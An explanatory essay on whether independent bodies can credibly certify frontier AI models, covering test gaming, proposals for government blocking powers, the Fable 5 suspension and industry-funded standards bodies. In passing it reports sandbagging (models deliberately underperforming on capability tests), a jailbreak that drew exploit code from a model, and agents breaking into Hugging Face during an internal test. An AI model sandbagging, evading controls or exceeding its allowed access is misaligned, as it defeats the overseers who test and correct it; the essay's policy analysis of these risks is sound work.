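# Can independent bodies credibly certify AI models, and what makes a test hard to game?

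## What certifying an AI model involves

Certification of an AI model is a written statement, from a body other than the company that built the model, that the model has met stated criteria. The debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train and sell. Developers test their models before release and publish some of the results, but customers, insurers and governments have little means of checking them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside scrutiny of the industry, points out that much of the evidence is confidential and takes expertise to interpret. Calls for an independent examiner multiplied in 2026, and *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) surveys American ones from legislators,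 the executive branch and the industry.

Three bodies outside the companies already test such models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates models for national-security risks under voluntary agreements. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), so both abbreviations are in use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside a government department, examines models before release, also by agreement. It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). METR, a non-profit, measures what frontier models can do and reviews developers' own risk assessments. It accepts no payment for this work.

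CAISI and AISI test models, but none of the three certifies them. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. AISI, the British institute, tests the newest systems as they appear, but it neither approves nor bans models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*.

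### Testing, auditing, certification, licensing and accreditation

A test produces a measurement, and somebody else may decide what to do about it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the example of the US road-safety agency, which crashes cars with dummies inside into walls and records what happens to the dummies. With an AI model, the examiner sets questions or tasks and records a score.

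Auditing means checking an organisation's records, activities and claims against evidence. In a yearly financial audit, for example, an outside accountant compares a company's books with invoices and bank statements. Brundage and colleagues split an AI audit into two activities. Verification confirms a specific claim, such as the amount of computing power used in training, while evaluation measures or characterises the AI systems and the organisation that runs them. They say both require deep access to information the company does not publish.

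A test by an outsider can fall well short of an audit. METR tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, but its post *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* asked people not to say that it had "audited" either model. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right or responsibility to report its findings to anyone outside the companies. There was no formal agreement that the findings would affect the models' release, and the testers lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

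A body that certifies something states that it meets requirements set in advance, as when a laboratory certifies that a lightbulb meets an electrical safety standard. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, treats an independent evaluation as a prerequisite for certification. Certifying a company's processes usually involves an audit, according to *What are the differences between accreditation and certification*, from the British standards body, BSI. In either case, even an excellent test is not enough for certification without an agreed pass mark.

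Licensing an AI model, as NTIA describes it, means mandatory certification before release. A driving licence works similarly, since people need an examiner's approval before they are allowed to drive. A manufacturer without a required licence is not allowed to sell its product, whereas one that lacks a voluntary certificate can still sell but may lose customers.

An accreditation body examines the laboratory that certifies the lightbulb, not the lightbulb itself. The Swiss SME Portal's *Accreditation and certification*, a government guide for small businesses, defines accreditation as a third party's formal recognition that such a laboratory is competent to perform specific tasks. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards but does not certify anyone. ISO's *How to become a certification body* notes that people sometimes think ISO issued a certificate because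 it names an ISO standard. Even specialists sometimes use the terms loosely. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain's national accreditation service could "certify" firms that evaluate AI, but in the standard vocabulary this would be accreditation.

### What the certificate is about

Someone has to choose what an AI certificate covers, whereas with a lightbulb this is obvious. The choice changes how much a pass means.

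The narrowest thing a body could certify is a set of model weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. The certificate would apply to every copy of the weights, including one that was stolen or one that was downloaded after the developer published them. It would be hard to earn, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the protections that the developer built around it.

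A certificate can instead cover a product made up of the model and its safeguards: filters that screen requests and answers, checks on who may open an account, and monitoring for abuse. Most customers use a model in this form. The certificate then depends on the safeguards as much as on the model's weights, so a company that loosens a filter has changed what the examiner approved.

The broadest certificates cover a company's practices, such as how it protects its weights from theft, who inside it can stop a release, and how it uses its own models before anyone else can. In other industries, certificates under ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, attest that a factory follows an orderly process, though its products may still be poor. Brundage and colleagues favour this scope for frontier developers, partly because a model can do harm while only the company's own staff are using it. They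 also warn of "abstraction errors", wrong conclusions drawn from treating one component as if it stood for the whole. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* reports an expert working group's recommendation that certification examine both the management system and the product. That seems the better fit for frontier models, though the certifying body would have to write and defend two sets of criteria.

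The object tested also matters when interpreting existing results. NIST says developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and Eastern Eye reports that AISI's researchers remove many of the restrictions found in public versions. These bodies are therefore testing something closer to the bare weights than to the product. A customer who took their findings as a verdict on the product would probably overestimate its danger. Using a product test to judge the weights would lead someone to underestimate the danger, which is the more serious mistake if the weights ever leak.

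### Two kinds of test, and two directions of gaming

Some tests require the model to reach a minimum score. The examiner sends it harmful requests and counts the refusals, or checks whether it answers honestly when a false answer would be more convenient. Tests of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice through making a toxic agent, instead set a maximum score, and a model that does not exceed it can be released.

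DualChem, a benchmark, or standardised test, contains both kinds. The data company Scale AI built it in partnership with CAISI and released it in October 2026. Its 600 chemistry questions have answers that could serve a legitimate purpose or a harmful one. Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on it. According to the company's own figures, reported in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), models generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best about 67%. Scale also looked at whether the models answered at all. In most cases, models answered even the questions they had identified as potentially dual-use. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not find that pattern.

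To a certifying body, lower accuracy would be reassuring, and so would a higher refusal rate on the riskiest questions. But customers pay for accuracy in chemistry, so a developer has a commercial reason to raise a score that a safety examiner would like to see low.

Gaming a test means getting a better result without having more of the property it is meant to measure. If a model needs a high score to pass, the obvious method is to train it on the questions or close copies of them. The model learns to refuse those requests but may still comply when a user words them differently. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they improve at the test more than at what it is meant to measure. Scale keeps the DualChem questions out of circulation for that reason.

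A developer wants a low score on a test of dangerous ability, so training the model on the answers would backfire. Gaming such a test means sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The developer can train the model to do badly on certain subjects, or the model can underperform on its own. Brundage and colleagues expect models to become more likely to underperform strategically as their capabilities grow.

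Weak elicitation can lead to the same low score even when everyone acts in good faith. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, tools, a larger computing budget or further training. An examiner who does little of it will find few of the model's dangerous abilities. The GPT-4 tests show how this can happen. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes documentation in which OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgment of the model's risky abilities would need experiments on the version it actually released and further training by the testers themselves. Without those steps, a low score was weak evidence that the model lacked those abilities.

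Examiners want the safeguards off when they test a model's abilities, because a model that refuses a chemistry question would get the same score as one that can't answer it. Refusal tests need the safeguards on, so a body that certifies a product has to examine at least two versions of the model. It also needs some assurance that both versions use the weights that the developer will release.

Precautions against one form of gaming may do little against the other. Secret questions make it harder to train a model to pass, and they also prevent a developer from teaching the model to fail those exact questions. Secrecy does not help if the model holds back on anything resembling weapons chemistry, or if the examiner has too little time. Too little effort by the examiner also makes the developer look better in refusal tests, because an examiner who tries only blunt requests will miss the disguised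 ones that get through.

### What a pass tells an outsider

A certificate is credible if an unsafe model is much less likely to pass than a safe one, and if people outside the process have reason to believe this.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the first condition. Suppose one model in five is unsafe, and a test catches 80% of the unsafe models and wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones. Of 1,000 models, 200 are unsafe and 40 of those pass, along with 760 of the 800 safe models. So 40 of the 800 certified models, or 5%, are unsafe. Certification therefore cuts the buyer's risk of getting an unsafe model from 20% to 5%. The table compares this case with two worse ones.

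| Invented case | Unsafe models that pass (of 200) | Safe models that pass (of 800) | Unsafe share of all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test catches 80% of unsafe models | 40 | 760 | 5% |
| Gaming cuts the catch rate to 30% | 140 | 760 | about 16% |
| Safe and unsafe models pass equally often | 190 | 760 | 20% |

In the last case, the buyer learns nothing from the certificate, however long or expensive the test was.

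The general rule is short. Let *p* be the share of models that are unsafe, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the rate at which the test wrongly fails safe models. The unsafe share among the passes is then

*p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

The test's contribution is the ratio (1 − *c*)/(1 − *f*), an unsafe model's chance of passing divided by a safe model's. It is about 0.21 in the first row of the table, 0.74 in the second and 1 in the third. The result also depends on the starting share of unsafe models, *p*, which no examiner controls. If half of all models were unsafe, about 17% of the models that passed the good test in the first row would be unsafe, slightly more than for the gamed test in the second row. These calculations treat safety as a yes-or-no property, but a model may be safe for one use and unsafe for another.

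Outsiders see only the passes, not the other quantities. In the example, gaming raises the number of certified models from 800 to 900, which could look from outside like an improvement in the models. The second condition therefore requires evidence about the test: which version of the model the examiners had, how hard they pushed it, what they found and whether they were free to report it. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether anyone softened or withheld bad news. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade an audit by how much its readers must take on trust. They consider level 1 the peak of current practice and levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out material deception by the company.

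Government testing does not automatically meet the second condition. CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform, and ABC News reports that Congress began asking why in August 2026. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, found that effective certification schemes in other sectors are commonly transparent, including about how assessments work and what the results mean. An AI examiner cannot be fully transparent, because developers could train their models on published questions. It could still publish its methods, the model version it tested and its error rates. Error rates are difficult to produce, however, because an examiner can measure them only on models whose safety somebody has already established by other means.

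## The case for a government body that can refuse release

CAISI and AISI examine the models that developers agree to show them, and neither can stop a release. Supporters of a stronger public body want a law that makes the examination compulsory and lets the government keep an unsafe model off the market.

Supporters of such a body argue that an unsafe model can harm people who had no say in its use. The developer earns the revenue, but if an AI-assisted attack disables a hospital's computers, the patients may never have used the model, and they had no chance to ask for a certificate or choose a safer supplier. A cautious customer who buys only certified models does little to protect them, because an attacker can pick the least protected model. Adam Gleave, who heads the research firm FAR.AI, said in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that "you're only as safe as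 the least safe model on the market."

Some of these harms would also be permanent. The prospect of a lawsuit gives most companies a reason to be careful with their products. But *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, observes that liability after a biological attack or a loss of control would not undo the event. A published warning would also do little if the developer could release the model anyway.

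Only a state can force a company to hand over a model or withdraw one. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. In the letter, published on the website of one signatory, ARI (2026), the coalition argues that voluntary commitments reach only as far as the companies allow. Governments also hold secret information about weapons and attackers. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants compulsory reviews, says outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace such reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

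The case for a power to refuse release depends on having a reasonably good test, because the power does not improve the test itself. In the earlier invented example, the good test failed 160 of the 200 unsafe models and 40 of the 800 safe ones. Under a voluntary scheme, developers could still release those 160 unsafe models without a certificate. A body that can refuse release would stop all of them, but it would also stop the 40 safe models. With the worthless test, it would stop only 10 unsafe models and 40 safe ones.

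### From licensing to Anthropic's framework

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured creating an agency that could grant and revoke licences for AI work above a certain level of capability. Two months later Markus Anderljung and colleagues developed the argument in the paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. They pointed out that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that misuse of a released model is hard to prevent, and that models can spread widely. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to the government, and some means of enforcement, with licensing as one option.

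Congress did not pass such a law, but by the summer of 2026 the heads of three leading developers were calling for outside testing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares their proposals. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a body like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight. Altman now favoured a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies.

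The most detailed proposal for a government power to block releases comes from Anthropic, a company that would be subject to it. The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, covers developers whose models take more than 10<sup>25</sup> (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

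The financial thresholds partly answer the objection that regulation protects incumbents. Large developers already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complicated approval process demands, and Axios reports critics' fear that the rules will entrench them. Under Anthropic's thresholds, a start-up would have no obligations until it became very large. Khan, responding to OpenAI's similar promise to spare small firms, argues that audits and evaluations still work like a tollbooth when a start-up reaches the frontier. The exemption also creates a safety risk, since a small company might one day train a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic acknowledges that the necessary computing power may fall and suggests basing the threshold on capabilities in future.

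The framework covers four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would test their models for each risk and publish a summary of the results. At least every six months, they would publish a report on the overall risk from their models, including the riskier ones that only their own staff use. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, have access to the developer's most capable models, and publish a review. The framework also includes measures to stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

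A government agency would read all this and could act if it found any of four violations:

- The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently qualified or disinterested.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the models, with their safeguards active, posed a significant risk of catastrophe in one of the four areas.

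The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could seek limits on models already in use. Anthropic suggests several limits on the agency's power, which legislators could combine. They could make it go to court for every remedy, with a temporary order available in an emergency. They could confine it to the four violations, so it could not act on its own assessment of risk. They could also require it to hold equally capable models to the same standards and give developers a fast appeal.

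This falls short of licensing, since a developer can release a model unless the agency steps in. If the agency may not use its own judgment of risk, it also relies heavily on the evaluator. It would have no grounds to act if government scientists thought a model was unsafe but the developer and a qualified evaluator with good access both concluded it was safe. Anthropic hopes the government will eventually be able to do the evaluator's job itself, which would close this gap but make the government responsible for both the finding and the sanction.

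Anthropic's later draft bill is narrower. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which cites an October 2026 Politico report. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the June proposals, but those required only a "significant risk" and made going to court optional. Imminence may be very hard to prove for a model that nobody outside the company has used yet. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable"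 but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. That bill would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

### OpenAI's alternative, and the problem of time and staff

OpenAI published its own blueprint on 2 June 2026, and Khan reproduces it with a commentary. Under the blueprint, once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, publish the findings and explain its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

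This design keeps a single official from standing between a company and its customers, and it limits delay. Khan accepts the first aim as legitimate but thinks the design has a serious drawback. The requirement would constrain developers least when CAISI was most overloaded, because a model could be released simply because the examiners were busy. She suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, shows how hard the problem is to avoid. MeriTalk reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. Release would generally depend on the developer carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but the developer could still release the model if the government did not finish in time.

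A developer could game a deadline of this kind by submitting its model when the agency was already busy, or by answering the examiners' questions slowly. Pausing the deadline while examiners wait for access would remove much of the incentive to stall.

Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told Axios that commercial pressure could easily cause any pre-release test to be rushed. She would instead make the main check a regular assessment of the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter. Examiners would then already know a model before its launch, and a short final check might be enough.

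The shortage of staff is a harder objection to answer. Khan estimates that a House draft of June 2026 implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. She does not expect computing power to be the main constraint at that level, because running a model for a test is much cheaper than training it. The difficulty is paying experts whom the industry also wants and building secure facilities for classified work. But there are only about five frontier developers, so Khan thinks direct government testing could be quicker to set up than a new profession of private assessors, though the workload would grow with the number of model versions and internal uses. CAISI would also have to hire people from the companies it examines, and Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint proposes no rules on recusal or cooling-off periods.

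The proposals differ most in who can stop a model and in what happens when time runs out.

| Proposal | Who examines the model | Who can stop a release | If the examiner is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | CAISI | Nobody | The developer may release |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | The developer and an independent evaluator | An agency, possibly only through a court | No fixed review period |
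| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Registered independent evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | No review period reported |
| American AI Security Act, November 2026 | The NSA | The government, if the developer does not carry out the NSA's recommendations | The developer may release |

### What governments can already do

On paper, US federal policy is voluntary. In his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), President Trump told agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which can be well before the public gets it. The order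 states that none of this authorises compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. The threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a model dangerous only in biology would fall outside it.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the general-purpose models with the greatest potential for widespread harm to test them, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself, demand access to do so and, where necessary, require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before release, so its power resembles only the second half of what Amodei wants, the ability to reverse a release.

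New York has chosen to test AI models without the power to refuse their release. In November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul launched a state programme at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists and computing power from a public-private partnership. The researchers will test advanced systems and give officials evidence for their decisions. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that they can study only what the companies make public. A state law that takes effect in January 2027 will require developers to disclose more but will not give the researchers access to unreleased models.

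Support in Congress for a stronger power has grown, but no law has passed. Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A separate Senate bill for mandatory reviews stalled on 29 September. Democrats won both chambers in November, but *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a forecast by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

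### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order that ruled out compulsory licensing, the US government in effect took two frontier models off the market. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

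On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using two of its models. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

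The department used export-control law, which normally governs the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. Its letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing the models to foreigners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the two legal grounds: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm considers both uses novel. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and in three earlier opinions it had told companies that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside.

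The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it ran the same tasks on other models, and that several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including its own older Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

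Administration officials described a much more serious problem in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. A source familiar with the calls said Anthropic dismissed the government's first concerns. A source close to the company denied this and said the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

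Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job. He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was required. Anthropic's account is more specific than the government's and names the models it tested, but the company had an obvious interest in the result. The most useful evidence would be CAISI's own findings from before the order. Anthropic says CAISI later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. That is hard to reconcile with an emergency, but it is also the company's own account.

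The government ended the suspension in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also refuses harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside its examiners and computing power for its tests.

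Opponents of a blocking power can cite this episode as a warning about political misuse. One official's letter singled out one company, and he could change the terms at will. CNA notes that the administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. None of the evidence shows that the June order was a reprisal, but there were no published criteria, so outsiders have no good way to rule that out. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

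The episode also weakens the objection, because the government acted without a licensing law. Anthropic opposed the order but repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in statute. A rule of equal treatment would have required officials to explain why they acted against Fable 5 and not the other models that, according to Anthropic, could do the same things. A licensing law would restrain the government only if it also stopped officials from using other powers against models. In its October draft, Anthropic tries to do this by prohibiting any other federal department or official from suspending a model.

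For now, the voluntary system is backed by a threat. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignore the executive order's procedure. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, calls the result a licensing regime that the government officially denies running. He adds that customers, especially in Europe, learned from the suspension not to depend on American models for anything essential.

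### Where the comparison with drugs and aircraft holds

Amodei argues that frontier models should go through rigorous testing before release, like cars, aircraft or drugs. In November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work underlies modern AI, called for an international authority modeled on drug control. As the Lebanese news site Libnanews describes his proposal, companies would have to present evidence for weighing a model's expected benefits against its possible harms before they could sell it. This puts a heavier burden on developers than Anthropic's framework, which lets them release a model unless an agency objects. An international authority could not compel a company by itself, so it would depend on national governments to give it access and enforce its decisions.

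The comparison with drug regulation fits the basic problem well. Patients cannot judge a drug's safety by looking at it, and the manufacturer holds most of the evidence. Drug regulators require the company to run trials to an agreed standard, then examine the data and refuse approval if the data are inadequate. A public body can therefore make the final decision without running every test itself, which partly eases the staffing problem. It also needs the power to reverse an approval, as aviation shows. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft after two crashes that killed 346 people.

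The comparison with drug approval is weaker when it comes to what the regulator approves. A drug is a fixed substance approved for particular conditions, whereas people use a general-purpose AI model for very different tasks, and the developer may give it new tools after release. Libnanews concludes that an approval would have to specify which uses and conditions the examiners looked at. Drug trials also count agreed outcomes such as deaths and recoveries, while some AI risks have no accepted measure yet.

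AI models also face people who are trying to make them fail. Anthropic doubts that any developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and says that recalling models over every narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry. An agency would therefore need a rule for telling minor jailbreaks from serious ones. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A shared scale would have been useful in June, when the dispute was largely about the first criterion. Khan's warning about industry influence on CAISI's methods also applies to this scale, because whoever sets it decides which jailbreaks count as dangerous. The government would need to set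 the final version itself.

An AI model can do damage before release, whereas a drug that a company never sells harms few people outside its trials. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal OpenAI test that involved an unreleased model. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of the most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to others and incidents outside structured testing, so the breach might not have qualified. Toner's quarterly assessments and Anthropic's risk reports would both cover unreleased models.

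Whether a model can be recalled depends on whether its weights have been published. Anthropic runs Fable 5 on computers it controls or rents, so it could switch the model off for everyone soon after the order arrived. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no later order can retrieve the copies, so the decision before release matters much more. The argument from permanent harm is strongest for these open models, but a national agency may also have the least power over them. Kahn notes that the most capable ones come from Chinese companies, which would not need an American agency's permission to publish them.

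## The case for independent certifiers under public oversight

A public agency that can block a release has to compete for examiners with an industry that can pay them far more, and the agency's leaders may change with each administration. Some proposals therefore assign the testing to an organisation outside government, under state supervision.

The simplest argument for independent certifiers is money. A body funded by the industry could pay salaries closer to what AI developers pay, and rent enough computing power for large tests, without waiting for Congress to approve the funds. It could also replace a test as soon as models outgrew it, whereas a US agency that writes binding rules normally has to publish a draft, take comments and be ready to defend the result in court. Those steps are slow, but they protect companies and the public from arbitrary rules. Arguing against a proposed state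 commission on AI safety standards, the California Chamber of Commerce warned that such standards could work like regulations without the usual procedural safeguards, in a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). A private body that changed its tests every few months would face the same complaint.

An outside body might also stay clear of party politics. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that CAISI's director resigned in July 2026 after about three months. The administration had already replaced its original choice for the post because he once worked for Anthropic. An organisation with its own board and income would be better protected from such upheavals, but politicians would still choose the officials who supervise it. A government could also still use export controls against a model, as the Commerce Department did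 in June.

### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis proposed a single US standards body for frontier models. He would model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokerages fund FINRA and, with few exceptions, must belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

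AI companies would provide most of the new body's funding. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, whose developers publish their models for others to use and modify. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis wants independent members to hold a majority, alongside people from industry and government.

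The body would set thresholds on a chosen set of benchmarks, and any model that reached them would count as "Frontier-class". The developer would hand the model over up to 30 days before release. Examiners would test it for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or get around safety controls. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests that bear on national security. The review would also cover some of the developer's practices, such as whether it watermarks AI-generated images and keeps the model's written reasoning readable to humans.

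At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, so a bad result would not by itself stop a release. Once the tests proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass before its developer could offer it in the United States. This requirement would apply to foreign models and models with published weights. Models below the thresholds would be exempt.

Defining the frontier by test scores has the advantage over computing power of covering small models that turn out to be unusually capable. But it also gives developers a reason to deliberately score just below the threshold on the benchmarks. Hassabis expects the opposite because he thinks the "frontier" label will carry prestige. He may be right while review is voluntary, but once a pass is compulsory, a developer with a model that might fail would have more to gain from staying below the threshold.

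Developers would help write the first tests, which is reasonable because they employ many of the relevant experts. But a company that helped write a test knows what is in it. Hassabis therefore wants the body to learn to write held-out tests without the developers and to replace outdated ones, perhaps every quarter. Until it can do this, its results will be easier to game, and during the same period it has to show that its tests are good enough to become compulsory.

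Hassabis does not specify who would make that judgment. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and scientific director of the AI safety non-profit LawZero, criticised the voluntary start, though he said he understood the pragmatic case for it. According to Kahn, Bengio wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system, and independent audits of whether companies met the body's standards. Setting a date in law for the move to a mandatory system, or having someone outside the industry apply a criterion for it, would partly meet his request for a roadmap.

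Critics of copying FINRA can point to its record. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, says its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one periodically than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting found that in the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it did not use the label, although SLCG counted at least 13 firms that deserved it. SLCG advises firms that sue over securities, so it has an interest in finding fault. Bennett's criticism is harder to dismiss because he ran FINRA's enforcement.

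Defenders of an industry-funded body can reply that control over the money matters more than its source. If the law fixed each developer's fee, a company could not pay less after a bad verdict. If there were only one body and certification were compulsory, an unhappy developer could not take its business to a rival. These are good replies, but the body would have far fewer funders than FINRA, which draws its income from thousands of brokerages. There are only about five frontier developers, so each would supply a large part of the budget, and the body would struggle if one failed or left the market.

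Much would then depend on the supervisor. Bloomberg reported in July that the Trump administration was considering such a body under the SEC. According to Kahn, the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation. Its expertise is in financial markets, so it could check the body's accounts and conflicts of interest, but it would need outside help to notice that a test for biological weapons had become too easy.

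### Competing certifiers with a state licence

In their 2023 paper *Regulatory Markets*, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a market of private regulators instead of a single body. The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license the regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper or better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that did not deliver the required outcomes.

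Public oversight of certifiers works best when the government can measure outcomes. With self-driving cars, it could compare crash rates and act against a certifier whose clients' cars crashed too often. There is no comparable rate for AI-assisted biological attacks, which everyone hopes will never happen, so a careless certifier could have the same clean record as a careful one for years. The government would have to judge the certifiers' methods instead, and for that it would still need some of the experts that the market was supposed to supply.

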